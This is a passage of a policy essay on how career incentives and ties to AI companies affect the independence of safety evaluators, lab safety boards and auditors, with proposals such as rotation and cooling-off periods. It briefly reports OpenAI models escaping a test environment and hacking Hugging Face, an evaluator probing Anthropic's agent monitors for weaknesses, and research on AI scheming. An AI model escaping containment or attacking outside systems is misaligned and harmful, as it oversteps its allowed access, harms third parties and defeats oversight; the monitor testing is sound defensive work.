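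People who worry about catastrophic risk are more likely to honour someone for raising an alarm, and some critics think they do so too readily. A paper quoted in Transformer compares research on "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues its own aims, with research on ape language 50 years ago, when scientists read too much into what their animals did. The paper warns that most claims about scheming come from a small, tight-knit group whose papers share authors, and that people already worried about AI may over-interpret the results. An evaluator who wanted this group's esteem would have a reason to exaggerate.

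University researchers in machine learning have had different standards. David Krueger of the University of Montreal told Transformer that until recently most academics considered research on existential risk "very fringe". Others complain that newcomers to the study of models' inner workings ignore the established literature and rediscover old methods. A dramatic warning that impressed safety researchers could therefore have embarrassed an evaluator in a university department. However, Transformer also reports that safety has become a popular subject in universities.

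Officials need findings they can use and defend. Kalkar and colleagues report that under California's new law, an organisation can win official approval by demonstrating expertise, independence and documented methods. METR says it provides technical help to the European AI Office and works with the British institute, so its evaluators can build a reputation with governments as well as companies.

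The groups overlap, however. Many people at the companies worry about catastrophic risk themselves, and some officials used to work with them. Transformer quotes Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, who attributed the popularity of one research method partly to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. If he is right, a company can influence what other groups consider good work. But Hendrycks called the enthusiasm "misguided", which suggests a prominent person in the field can criticise a company's favourite ideas in public.

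In the worked example, an overseer who gave the industry a weight of 0.5 waited until she was 67% sure of a danger before reporting it. Suppose a fifth of her total concern for her future moved from the companies to people who honour those who raise alarms, while the public's weight stayed at 0.5. The companies would then have a weight of 0.3 and the second group 0.2. Her expected loss of esteem from reporting would fall from 2 to 1, and her threshold for reporting would fall to 44%. These numbers are invented, like the original ones, but they illustrate how overlap with a group of worried people could make evaluators stricter.

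The effect would depend on the report's subject. People who worry about extinction might honour a warning about rogue AI agents but take little interest in one about a chatbot that gives bad medical advice. Kalkar and colleagues find that lawmakers and others have designed independent verification mainly around catastrophic risks from frontier models, and warn of "ideological capture" as well as capture by industry. Evaluators do examine everyday harms, as Transluce's report on mental health shows, but this work may do less for their careers.

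This may explain why critics accuse the same organisations of opposite faults. Bak-Coleman dismisses claims that AI is about to destroy humanity as the work of cranks, and sees the evaluators as part of a network built around such fears. The campaigners for a ban complain that evaluators rarely mention extinction. Both could be partly right, because an evaluator might be quick to warn about AI in general, which pleases one audience, but slow to accuse a particular company of carelessness, which would annoy another.

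METR's record on this is mixed. Buck, in classifying such assessments, says its Frontier Risk Report deliberately made it very hard to compare the four companies. That is consistent with an overseer depending on the industry's esteem, but Buck also offers an innocent explanation, which is that companies share more information when a report won't rank them against their competitors. METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports, by contrast, named the company and disagreed with it.

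### The resignations of autumn 2026

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned that AI could cause human extinction. Coxon said that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026). By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left the company and called its culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports (2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary.

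These cases show that people close to the companies' safety work can criticise the companies in public. They are weak evidence of what penalty an overseer would face for criticism, because Coxon and Robinson were employees and gave up their jobs to speak. Their next jobs would be better evidence, but only a few months have passed. People who stayed silent because they feared the consequences would not appear in the news. The former OpenAI employee who described the company's review of papers would talk to Transformer only anonymously, for fear of professional retaliation, though we can't tell whether any would have followed.

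Events that same autumn also suggest that warning about AI is different from criticising a company. According to the Center for AI Safety, Evan Hubinger, who led Anthropic's alignment research, publicly put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10%, while judging current models to be low-risk. Hubinger gave that estimate as a senior employee, whereas Coxon accused the companies of irresponsibility when leaving. Two people are too few to establish a rule, but evaluators may also find it safer to say that a technology is frightening than that their employer is negligent.

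On 8 October 2026, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. People who agree with him see a job at a lab as something to give up, so they might lose respect for an evaluator who accepted one. His call could also produce more overseers who know the companies from the inside and don't want to go back, although they might still have friends and shares there. Evaluators have some connection to this audience, as LawZero, the nonprofit Bengio founded, has a profile of METR's chief executive, *Beth Barnes*, on its website.

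### The missing measurements

No one appears to have published a count of where AI evaluators go when they leave. A useful count would include everyone who left METR, Apollo Research and the public institutes over several years, even those who took ordinary jobs elsewhere, and would record which jobs they had sought. If 30 out of 100 joined AI companies, the other 70 might have had good alternatives or might have applied to the companies and been rejected, and these two explanations have opposite implications for the first premise.

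Researchers could test the second premise by comparing the later careers of evaluators who worked on unfavourable reports with those of equally able colleagues who did not. Company records of rejected applicants would help, but companies have little reason to release them.

Researchers also have not compared the findings of evaluators with different backgrounds. Reports usually give a team's collective judgement, and there are still too few of them to separate the effect of a team's background from differences between models. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks companies to admit several organisations with different viewpoints and let them publish their disagreements. This would help because, if teams with and without former lab employees examined the same evidence, any consistent difference between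 their conclusions would be informative, particularly if later events showed which team was right.

Publishing drafts would show whether companies' comments soften reports. METR published the original and an updated version of its May review of Anthropic, with an account of the differences. If evaluators routinely did the same with the drafts from before and after a company comments, readers could see whether the evaluators had removed any criticisms and whether new evidence justified it.

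## Staffing lab safety boards

Lab safety boards are small enough that one can ask whose good opinion each member will need next. OpenAI has given AI specialists prominent seats on its committee, while Anthropic has filled its trust with people who made their names in other fields. The two companies have in effect taken opposite positions on the last of the five premises, which concerns whether insiders' expertise is worth the risk that they will be lenient.

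### OpenAI's committee

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was a member of the Safety and Security Committee that the company formed in May 2024 (OpenAI, 2024). He left that September, according to *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board* (Morris, 2024). Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. The other members were then the chief executive of the website Quora, a retired general who had run the National Security Agency, and a lawyer who had been a senior executive at Sony.

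In September 2026, Paul Christiano joined the board and safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was joining the company's board too, but the foundation says he is only a non-voting observer there.

Paul Christiano led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, from 2017 to 2021. According to Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board*, he has warned of a catastrophic loss of human control and said that the industry, including OpenAI, is not on course to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. His appointment to OpenAI's board is evidence against the premise that the industry thinks less of strict overseers, although warning about the whole industry may annoy a company less than blocking one of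 its products.

Christiano remains a senior adviser at the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but because of his appointment at OpenAI, he will stay out of all the center's model evaluations and all its work on OpenAI. The pool of experts is so small that appointing him as an overseer took a leading evaluator away from the government's evaluations. Financial News' *OpenAI Recruits Former U.S. AI Safety Official as Director* (2026) also mentions criticism that AI companies hire officials to influence regulation.

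The committee has final authority over releases of new models, according to Jordan News. The foundation's directors choose their own successors, so managers do not formally pick the people who oversee them, but Altman rejoined the board in 2024. The announcement of Christiano's appointment did not mention pay or term length.

### Anthropic's trust

The Long-Term Benefit Trust had four members and one vacancy in late October 2026, according to *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026). Neil Buddy Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, a global health charity. Richard Fontaine runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. Ben Bernanke, who chaired the US Federal Reserve from 2006 to 2014, joined in July, as Anthropic confirms on its website. Stubbs, who helped discover that the expansion of the universe is accelerating,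 joined in October.

None of the four built a career in AI, though Stubbs uses AI tools in his research every day. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the Trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety.

*Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* (Weinberg and Pau, 2026) reports, citing a person familiar with the matter, that trustees receive hundreds of thousands of dollars a year and often attend board meetings. That much money could make trustees want to keep their seats, especially if they otherwise earn a charity or university salary.

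According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), the Trust elects and removes most of Anthropic's directors and gets advance notice of some major actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model. But one of the four directors it had elected resigned in May, and the seat was still empty in early October. That left three directors the Trust had elected and three it had not, with the chief executive able to break a tie, so the slow appointment temporarily gave management the deciding vote.

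Anthropic's stock-market listing in November 2026 created a rival to the Trust's power. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the seven co-founders together hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters put to shareholders, including the election of directors whom the Trust does not choose. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes a similar check in the original design, which let a large majority of stockholders make changes, with the required majority growing over time. Even trustees who want nothing for themselves may avoid a dispute they expect the Trust to lose.

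The board's safety and risk committee consists of Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to a Reuters report in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Anthropic points out that Narasimhan has overseen the development and approval of more than 35 medicines. He can probably tell when a safety trial is badly run, even if he can't judge the details of a test on a language model.

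### Companies without such a body

Most other leading developers have kept these decisions inside the company. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework referred serious risks to councils of Google staff, and Meta's 2025 framework left the decision to release a model to a leadership team. xAI, now part of SpaceX, does not appear to have set up an equivalent.

An employee on an internal council may be well informed and conscientious, but the company she is checking pays her salary and decides whether she is promoted. Companies that keep their December commitments to the White House will soon need people other than these employees for their independent board committees.

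### Whose opinion the members need

The table gives a rough judgement of each member's main audience after serving, based on their careers because none of them has published plans for what they will do next.

| Member | Other work | Likely main audience |
|---|---|---|
| Zico Kolter (OpenAI) | Professor of machine learning | Machine-learning researchers, many of them at AI companies |
| Paul Christiano (OpenAI) | Government adviser, founder of a research nonprofit | AI safety researchers, governments and AI companies |
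| Neil Buddy Shah (Anthropic) | Head of a health charity | Donors and health ministries |
| Richard Fontaine (Anthropic) | Head of a think tank | Donors and national security officials |
| Ben Bernanke (Anthropic) | Retired central banker | Economists and the public |
| Chris Stubbs (Anthropic) | Professor of physics | Physicists and his university |

Kolter most resembles the tenured professor described near the start, whose job is safe but whose standing depends partly on people at the labs. When he joined OpenAI's board in 2024, he was also advising Gray Swan, a start-up that sells security testing for AI models. Christiano has several audiences, and the safety researchers among them would probably think less of him if he approved a dangerous model.

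Anthropic's trustees seem much less dependent on the AI industry, but this could change if their organisations came to rely on it for money. Shah and Fontaine both run organisations that need donors, and thousands of people at AI companies have recently become rich.

Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar's career is a reason not to read too much into the table. A former California Supreme Court justice, he became a trustee in January 2026. On paper he resembled the invented retired judge, whose reputation depended on other lawyers, and his professorship at Stanford Law School gave him an excellent outside option. But by August he had left to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer, as Anthropic announced.

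Nothing published suggests that Cuéllar was lenient as a trustee or discussed the job for long before he left. But his move shows that a seat on the Trust can lead to a senior post at the company, and the remaining trustees now know this. The Trust's rules bar trustees from owning shares in Anthropic, but they evidently did not stop one from going straight to work there. A ban on working for the company for two or three years after leaving the Trust would prevent that. It would discourage few candidates like Bernanke, who have little reason to want such a job.

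### The crisis of November 2023

The best-known case of directors acting against an AI company's chief executive began with a small dispute over an academic paper. In October 2023, Helen Toner, an OpenAI director and a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, published *Decoding Intentions* with two colleagues. The paper examined how governments and companies can make their promises believable. It praised Anthropic for holding back its chatbot and linked the release of ChatGPT to corner-cutting by competitors.

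Altman complained to Toner that the paper could hurt OpenAI while a federal agency was investigating it. Toner later said that Altman then misled other directors to try to push her off the board, and that the board was already seriously discussing whether to dismiss him.

On 17 November, four of the six directors removed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. The four were Toner, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, Quora's Adam D'Angelo and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. The board explained little more in public. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, unless the board resigned. Sutskever was among them, and said he regretted his part in the decision. Within five days Altman was back as chief executive, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever were off the board.

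Toner stayed at her Georgetown research centre and became its interim executive director in 2025. McCauley joined Toner in calling for governments to regulate AI companies. Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and co-founded Safe Superintelligence, which investors valued at $32 billion the following year. D'Angelo kept his board seat and became a founding member of the safety committee. According to Fortune (2026), former directors testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that Altman had misled them, but the jury ruled against Musk.

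Of the four directors who acted against Altman, two lost their seats and do not appear to have taken comparable ones at other frontier companies, one raised billions of dollars from investors, and one stayed on the board. Acting against the chief executive did not end anyone's career. The last two recovered best within the industry, and one of them had publicly changed his mind while the other had helped negotiate Altman's return. This fits the idea that the industry forgives dissenters who back down, but four people are too few to establish it.

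Toner could risk losing her seat because a university paid her and her reputation depended largely on people who work on public policy. This fits the Chinese evidence, in which directors were tougher when their prospects lay outside the company. Nobody can know whether she would have voted the same way if she had hoped to work at OpenAI.

The case is weak evidence about what directors lose by making a strict safety finding, because the board did not dismiss Altman over one. In 2024, a law firm's review for the new board found that a breakdown in trust, not concerns about product safety, had led to the dismissal. Employees also had reasons to object besides disliking strict directors. The board had barely explained its decision, and many employees were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. One public revolt also can't show how many directors at other companies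 saw a problem and decided to say nothing.

The OpenAI case shows a limit on staffing as a remedy. The directors had the legal power to remove Altman, and at least two of them did not depend on the industry for a living. They lost because the staff and the main investor could leave, and most of the directors who had tried to hold Altman to account lost their own seats. Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter, in a Harvard Law paper that Fortune describes, use the term "Ben & Jerry's risk" for a related danger, that people appointed to guard a company's mission may harm investors and also achieve the opposite of what they intended.

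### Eminent outsiders

One argument for appointing people who are late in their careers or eminent in another field is that they have less to lose. Westphal and Khanna found that directors shunned high-status dissenters less, which supports appointing eminent people. The evidence on age points the other way. Although retirement removes a reason to stay silent, it doesn't motivate anyone to speak, and younger directors in China dissented more than older ones.

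The main drawback of keeping industry insiders off a safety board is the loss of expertise. When Congress pushed experts with conflicts of interest off the FDA's advisory committees, average expertise fell and votes for approval rose. A trustee who can't tell whether a test for dangerous behaviour worked has to ask someone, usually a manager at the company. The trustee may then defer to the company as much as an ambitious insider would, as bank regulators did with mathematical models they couldn't follow.

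Mixing insiders and outsiders on a board could help. In the earlier invented example, an insider recognised 90% of serious flaws and reported 54%, while an outsider recognised and reported 40%. Suppose they sit on the same board, and the outsider recognises only flaws that the insider also recognises. The outsider reports 40%, and the insider reports six-tenths of the 50% that the outsider misses, which adds 30% and brings the total to 70%.

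Two insiders who kept quiet about the same flaws would still report only 54%. If they kept quiet about different ones, they would report about 76% and beat the mixed board. Mixing therefore helps most when insiders keep quiet about the same flaws, which is likely if they all fear the same company. It helps even more if the insider will privately tell the outsider about flaws she would not report under her own name, because the board could then report up to 90%.

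### One long term

Under the one-year terms in Anthropic's original plan, a trustee who wants to stay needs her colleagues' approval every year. A nonrenewable term of, say, six years would remove this pressure.

The evidence for long terms without reappointment is better than for most of the other remedies. Chinese directors dissented more once they could no longer be reappointed. American utility commissions with longer terms also reviewed prices more often, although other differences between states might explain that.

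But knowledge of AI goes out of date quickly. Someone who began a six-year term in December 2020 would have joined two years before the release of ChatGPT. A long term also protects a member who stops doing the work, so somebody outside management would need the power to remove members for neglect or misconduct. According to loops, the agreement governing Anthropic's Trust was still unpublished in early October 2026, so outsiders could not check who had that power.

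Even with a non-renewable term, a board member in her final year might start to think about working for the company she oversees, so a long term works best with a ban on taking such a job.

### Who nominates the members

Who nominates a safety board's members matters because, in Levit and Malenko's model, directors build the reputation that pleases whoever controls appointments. American audit firms also received harsher reviews in the few cases where their association appointed the review team.

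Neither company lets its managers choose their overseers freely, but both give them some influence over the choice. Anthropic's trustees consult the company about their successors. Anthropic also used a stock-exchange exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the board's nominating committee, which would normally have only independent members. She may know better than anyone what skills the board lacks, but directors who hope to keep their seats now have another reason to want her approval.

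A scientific academy, a group of universities or a state attorney general could nominate some of the members instead. Each would have its own loyalties. Academies might choose prominent researchers whose students work at the labs, and an elected official might choose allies. The SEC replaced almost the entire board of the American audit regulator after 2025, which is a reason not to let one politician or agency fill all the seats.

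Outside nominators might also be slow, and the tie-break at Anthropic shows why that matters. If they miss a deadline, the remaining independent members could fill the vacancy.

### Recording dissent

The public learned from Kolter's court testimony that OpenAI's committee had twice requested a delay. If a company had to publish each such request and what happened next, a member who lost an argument could still alert regulators, investors and customers. In China, dissenting votes drew responses from regulators, shareholders and lenders.

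Publishing members' names with their votes is riskier, because dissenting board members in China were less likely to keep their seats and named journal reviewers recommended fewer rejections. A board could instead publish the number of votes on each side and the reasons, and withhold the names until the members have left.

Anonymous dissent requires a committee large enough that others can't easily tell who dissented. Anthropic's safety and risk committee had only two members in October 2026, so either could identify the other's dissent, and managers could probably guess whose it was. A committee of five or more would give better protection.

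The Trust can already publish disagreements in Anthropic's annual account of the company's progress on its mission. The *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) ends with a commentary by the trustees. But a yearly report comes too late to affect most releases. If the board published more often, it would have to remove trade secrets and details that could help attackers, and members might avoid formal votes by settling their differences in private.

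### A staff for the board

A board of eminent outsiders needs someone who does not answer to management to explain the technology. It could employ a few researchers and give them full access to the company's models and internal discussions. Only the board could dismiss them. Outside evaluators could also report to the board, but the board's own staff would be there all year and could tell members which questions to ask.

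Money is not a serious obstacle. Ten researchers at the top salary in the METR advertisement mentioned earlier would cost about $5.8 million a year. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, which averages more than $5.8 million an hour.

No study has tested such a staff at an AI company. The closest evidence is indirect and comes from the NIH, which gained slightly more from its reviewers' expertise than it lost to their bias, under rules that shielded the reviewers from applicants.

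The researchers, though, would be young specialists with long careers ahead of them, much like the 28-year-old evaluator. Hiring them lets the board members be independent, but it shifts the dependence on the industry's esteem to their staff, where fewer people will notice it. The board could reduce this dependence by offering permanent posts and keeping researchers' names off its findings. It could also ask a researcher from a different background to check the most important findings. Members would still have to take much of the researchers' advice on trust, but they could at least compare it with what the managers told them.

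## Staffing auditors and embedded evaluators

A safety board can protect its own researchers by giving them permanent posts, but outside evaluators usually work at an AI company by invitation. Since March 2026, some evaluators have worked in the companies' offices, among people who might later hire them.

### From a three-week visit to a permanent desk

In the first of these embedded assessments, one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to get past some of the systems that monitor the company's own AI agents. According to Charnock and colleagues, the evaluator found several previously unknown weaknesses, and Anthropic fixed one of them within a day. METR's public report described no procedure for escalating a finding if Anthropic refused to act on it.

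The second assessment followed an accident in July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research investigated at OpenAI's offices for six days, four more than planned. They took no payment from OpenAI, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*.

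OpenAI limited what the investigators could examine. It asked them to look only at the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's own report also covered what happened before the attack and in the days afterwards. The investigators could not query the model involved or inspect the relevant infrastructure data directly. They also had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. None of this suggests that they softened their report, but restricted access can limit what evaluators are able to report even when they want nothing from the company.

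In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised embedded evaluators ongoing access, with desks, company laptops and permissions like those of Anthropic's own risk-assessment staff. OpenAI's Sam Altman made a similar pledge on 12 September. By mid-October, Anthropic had started to give a METR team this access, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The team has six members, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Mowshowitz notes that when OpenAI signed its November agreements with METR and three other assessors, it presented them as meeting its commitments under the White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge.

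Anthropic also chose a very different kind of evaluator. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic announced that Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consultancy Accenture, would test its models and safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture, although Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better.

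Accenture and Anthropic were already business partners. In December 2025, they formed a joint business group and planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Claude (Anthropic, 2025). Accenture had agreed to a similar partnership with OpenAI a few days earlier, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025).

Accenture's consultants may depend little on the AI industry's esteem, but Accenture earns money by helping customers use the products it is evaluating. METR was in nearly the opposite position at OpenAI, because it took no payment for the investigation but employs several people who came from AI companies. Rules about money would therefore address more of the problem at Accenture than at METR.

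### Who decides what the public sees

Companies and evaluators also disagree about what evaluators may publish. In the November assessment described earlier, Anthropic withheld most of the key evidence, but METR had the right to say whether its findings depended on what was withheld. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some of the withheld evidence was hard even to describe without revealing it.

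METR was still willing to correct Anthropic in public. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research a great deal, though by less than a factor of two. In a private version of the same report, it gave a best estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, describes how METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". An evaluator anxious to please the company would probably have let this pass, though a dispute over wording harms a company much less than a delayed product does.

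Amodei has proposed that a company could remove material that is commercially sensitive, legally privileged, dangerous to security or confidential to someone else, but not a finding that is merely unfavourable. A finding can be both unfavourable and commercially sensitive, because almost anything about how fast a company is improving its models would interest its competitors. Someone employed by neither side could read the disputed passages and decide which to publish.

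Charnock and colleagues also discuss an exit clause, which would let a company block the findings entirely as long as the public learned that an assessment had taken place. This might persuade more companies to take part, but it would also give evaluators a strong reason to stay on good terms with the company, since it could block a report it disliked. Charnock and colleagues prefer a guarantee that companies can't block publication, and want detailed public reports at least every three months.

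### Working among future colleagues

Evaluators who work in a company's offices can learn things that outsiders can't. Employees may say more in casual conversation than in a formal interview, and may mention worries they haven't raised with their managers. An evaluator who attends meetings and reads internal messages can notice when the company's official account leaves something out.

An embedded evaluator therefore needs good relations with the staff to do her job. If they stop talking to her after a harsh report, she will find fewer flaws next time, so she may soften the report even if she does not care what they think of her. She is like the honest adviser in Morris's model, who sometimes gives bad advice so that people will listen to her later.

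A long posting also lets a lab assess an evaluator as a possible hire. The lab learns little about her from a report by a team of six, but people who have worked beside her for a year know how able and how difficult she is. As in Holmström's model of career concerns, this should make her work harder. It could also make her stricter or more lenient, depending on what the lab wants in a colleague.

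Embedded evaluators will also become friends with the company's staff. The supermarket cashiers Kwak described were influenced only by colleagues they often shared shifts with, which suggests that a year in the same office would influence evaluators more than the six days at OpenAI. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that working close to a company's staff for a long time could threaten evaluators' independence. They still favour continuous assessment, because AI companies change their models and safeguards so quickly that findings soon go out of date.

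Inspectors in some other industries normally have daily contact with the companies they inspect, but those companies can't remove them. In the United States, for example, a plant may not slaughter animals for food unless a federal inspector is present. Gyges objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has there. An evaluator at Anthropic needs the company's goodwill to continue her work as well as to further her career.

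### Rules for bankers, auditors and nuclear inspectors

Amodei's September essay compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors who work inside banks. For one year after leaving their jobs, American law bars senior bank examiners from taking paid work at a bank they supervised. The law applies to those who had continuing, broad responsibility for that bank for at least two months of their final year. The same rule for AI evaluators would not cover those who worked on METR's three-week pilot or the six-day investigation at OpenAI, but it could cover the leader of the team now at Anthropic.

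American audit law also requires a one-year gap before someone who worked on a company's audit takes a top executive or financial post there. If an auditor moves sooner, the audit firm can't audit that company, so the firm has a reason to discourage the move. But the rule covers only a few senior posts, so a direct copy of it would not stop the 28-year-old evaluator from taking a research job at the lab she had just assessed.

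A one-year cooling-off period can also be easy to bear if the job afterward is good enough, and the evidence on such periods in government was mixed.

AI companies have their own reason to want these waiting periods, because an evaluator who has seen a company's secrets might take them to a competitor. Charnock and colleagues suggest a delay before evaluators can join competitors, and separately propose one before they can join the company they assessed. A contract with only the delay for competitors could make an evaluator more dependent on the opinion of the company she inspected, because that company might be the only frontier lab that could hire her during the delay.

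The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two resident inspectors at each plant and rotates them so that they don't become too familiar with the people they inspect. Charnock and colleagues cite its rules as a model for rotating evaluators. Rotation interrupts friendships, but each new evaluator has to learn the company's systems from the beginning.

An example with invented numbers illustrates the trade-off. Suppose an evaluator recognises 40% of serious flaws in her first six months at a company, 70% in the next six and 80% after that. She reports everything she recognises at first, but the share she reports falls by ten percentage points every six months as she gets to know people. If the company has one evaluator at a time, the average share of flaws reported depends on how long each one stays:

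| Length of posting | Average share of serious flaws reported |
|---|---|
| 6 months | 40% |
| 1 year | 52% |
| 2 years | 56% |
| 3 years | 52% |

With these numbers, a two-year posting is best, and replacing evaluators every six months is worse than leaving them for three years. The best length would be shorter if evaluators became lenient faster, and longer if they needed more time to learn the systems. Nobody has measured either rate in AI.

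Rotation also does less to reduce career dependence than to limit the influence of friendship. An evaluator who moves from Anthropic to OpenAI works with new people, but she may hope for a job at either company. Anthropic might also object to her taking its secrets to a competitor's office. Alternating work on frontier AI with work for banks, hospitals or other users of AI would reduce career dependence more, because she could build a reputation with different employers.

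### What the rules for AI evaluators cover

Existing and proposed rules for AI evaluation are more specific about payment and qualifications than about careers. The table lists the main ones. Brundage and colleagues describe AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, Charnock and colleagues describe the rules for Illinois and the European Union, and Kalkar and colleagues describe the rest.

| Rule | Status | What it requires |
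|---|---|---|
| AEF-1 | Standard for evaluators | Payment that does not depend on results; disclosure of possible conflicts of interest, including financial dependence |
| Illinois SB 315 | Law | Large frontier developers hire a third party each year to audit their compliance with the law, starting in 2028 |
| California SB 813 | Law | Organisations that want state approval must demonstrate expertise, independence and documented methods |
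| California AB 1405 | Law | AI auditors register with the state by 2029 |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Law creating a pilot | The state may select up to five organisations to assess AI systems against its risk standards |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Federal bill | Large frontier developers undergo an assessment every six months by organisations licensed through the Commerce Department |
| EU code of practice | Code for companies that sign it | Qualified, independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations |

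AEF-1 is the clearest about money. It doesn't let payment depend on results, so a company can't pay an evaluator more for a favourable report, though it can still give her a job later. According to Charnock and colleagues, the AI Evaluator Forum's separate conditions for embedded work also rule out other rewards that depend on the outcome. An explicit job offer in return for leniency would break those conditions, but an evaluator who hopes to be hired may be lenient without one.

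Disclosure rules could cover evaluators' job prospects. The checklist METR completed for its November assessment covered only employment at the time, so an evaluator's job talks with Anthropic did not change the answer. A simple improvement would be to add questions about job applications, conversations with recruiters and offers in the past two years. But disclosure helps only if readers can adjust for the conflict, and in the auditing research described earlier, investors could not.

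The Illinois and California laws and the European code all refer to independence. Kalkar and colleagues' summaries of the American laws mention no limits on evaluators' next jobs or on friendships with company staff, but the word "independence" is broad enough to cover both. California's Government Operations Agency, which will approve organisations under SB 813, could therefore ask applicants for a policy on job moves as evidence of their independence. Companies do not have to use an approved organisation, though, so a strict policy might drive them to unapproved evaluators.

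An Ohio bill comes closer to treating the AI industry as a single audience. It would create a voluntary licence for organisations that demonstrate their independence from the industry, not just from the company they are checking. Depending on how officials interpreted this test, it could exclude organisations that recruit heavily from AI companies.

Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Whether Accenture meets these criteria depends partly on how much it expects to earn from its business with Anthropic. METR could also have trouble meeting the requirement of operational independence, because its work at Anthropic relies on equipment and office space that Anthropic provides.

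### Managing ties without excluding everyone

Brundage and colleagues would let recent employees of AI companies work on audits as subcontractors with a narrow technical task, but not lead the audits. For example, a former OpenAI engineer could explain how a training system worked, while someone with fewer ties decided how serious a fault was. They concede that the lead auditor might be a front for a subcontractor who did the real work.

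One suggested safeguard is for lead auditors to sign their findings, which has improved results in financial auditing. This seems to conflict with the finding that journal reviewers recommended fewer rejections when their names were revealed. The difference may come from who reads the name. Investors and regulators can hold an auditor responsible for a bad audit, while an author mainly learns whom to blame for a rejection. Signing an AI audit would therefore be more useful if insurers and officials relied on the report, and riskier if the company were its only attentive reader.

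Brundage and colleagues also want audit firms to avoid relying heavily on one client. Other fields often cap one client's share at 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees, but this limit would be hard to meet in frontier AI. A firm that split its work equally among the six companies that made the December commitments would earn 16.7% of its fees from each. It would need at least seven equal clients to stay below 15%. Auditing ordinary businesses' use of AI would bring in other clients and let the firm's staff build reputations outside frontier AI.

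They wanted progress by the end of 2026 towards payment models that don't make auditors directly dependent on money from the companies they audit. Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture suggests that the largest new investment is still going into audits with that dependence.

Charnock and colleagues recommend rotation, cooling-off periods and disclosure, but oppose excluding everyone who has past connections with a frontier AI company. They argue that this would be impractical and undesirable because so few people have the necessary expertise. They therefore consider it especially important to disclose and manage conflicts.

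Their objection is persuasive, and a ban on past ties would also target the wrong people. It would exclude an engineer who left a lab in disgust and never wants to return, but admit the 28-year-old evaluator, who has never worked at one and hopes to. A rule about future jobs would address the problem better and exclude fewer experts, though some ambitious people would refuse to become evaluators if the work delayed a career at a lab.

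### Letting someone else choose the evaluator

Kalkar and colleagues propose a fund that would collect fees. If that fund assigned evaluators to companies, the companies could not walk away from an auditor, so the auditor would no longer share the honest mechanic's reason to offer a tune-up when a car needs a new engine. Review teams that the American audit profession appointed itself were harsher than those that firms chose, which is consistent with this argument, though the sample of appointed teams was small.

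Assignment would protect an evaluation organisation better than it would protect its staff. A lab that could not replace METR could still refuse to hire a METR evaluator years later. The fund's managers would need expertise to judge who was qualified, and might come from the same small community. They could leave less room for favours by ranking applicants openly against published criteria and choosing among the qualified by lot.

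The hardest question is whether a company could reject individual evaluators. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, needs a country's consent before designating a particular inspector to work there. Charnock and colleagues point out that this partly protects industrial secrets. An AI company would have a similar reason to vet evaluators. But an unlimited veto would let it reject anyone known to be strict, and evaluators would again have to care about their reputation with the industry. The company could instead raise security objections with the body that assigns evaluators, which would then decide.

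Because few organisations are qualified, a draw would often pick the same ones, and METR already works with both Anthropic and OpenAI. Connecticut's pilot programme is small, but it may help by giving up to five organisations experience and official standing.

### A second team outside the building

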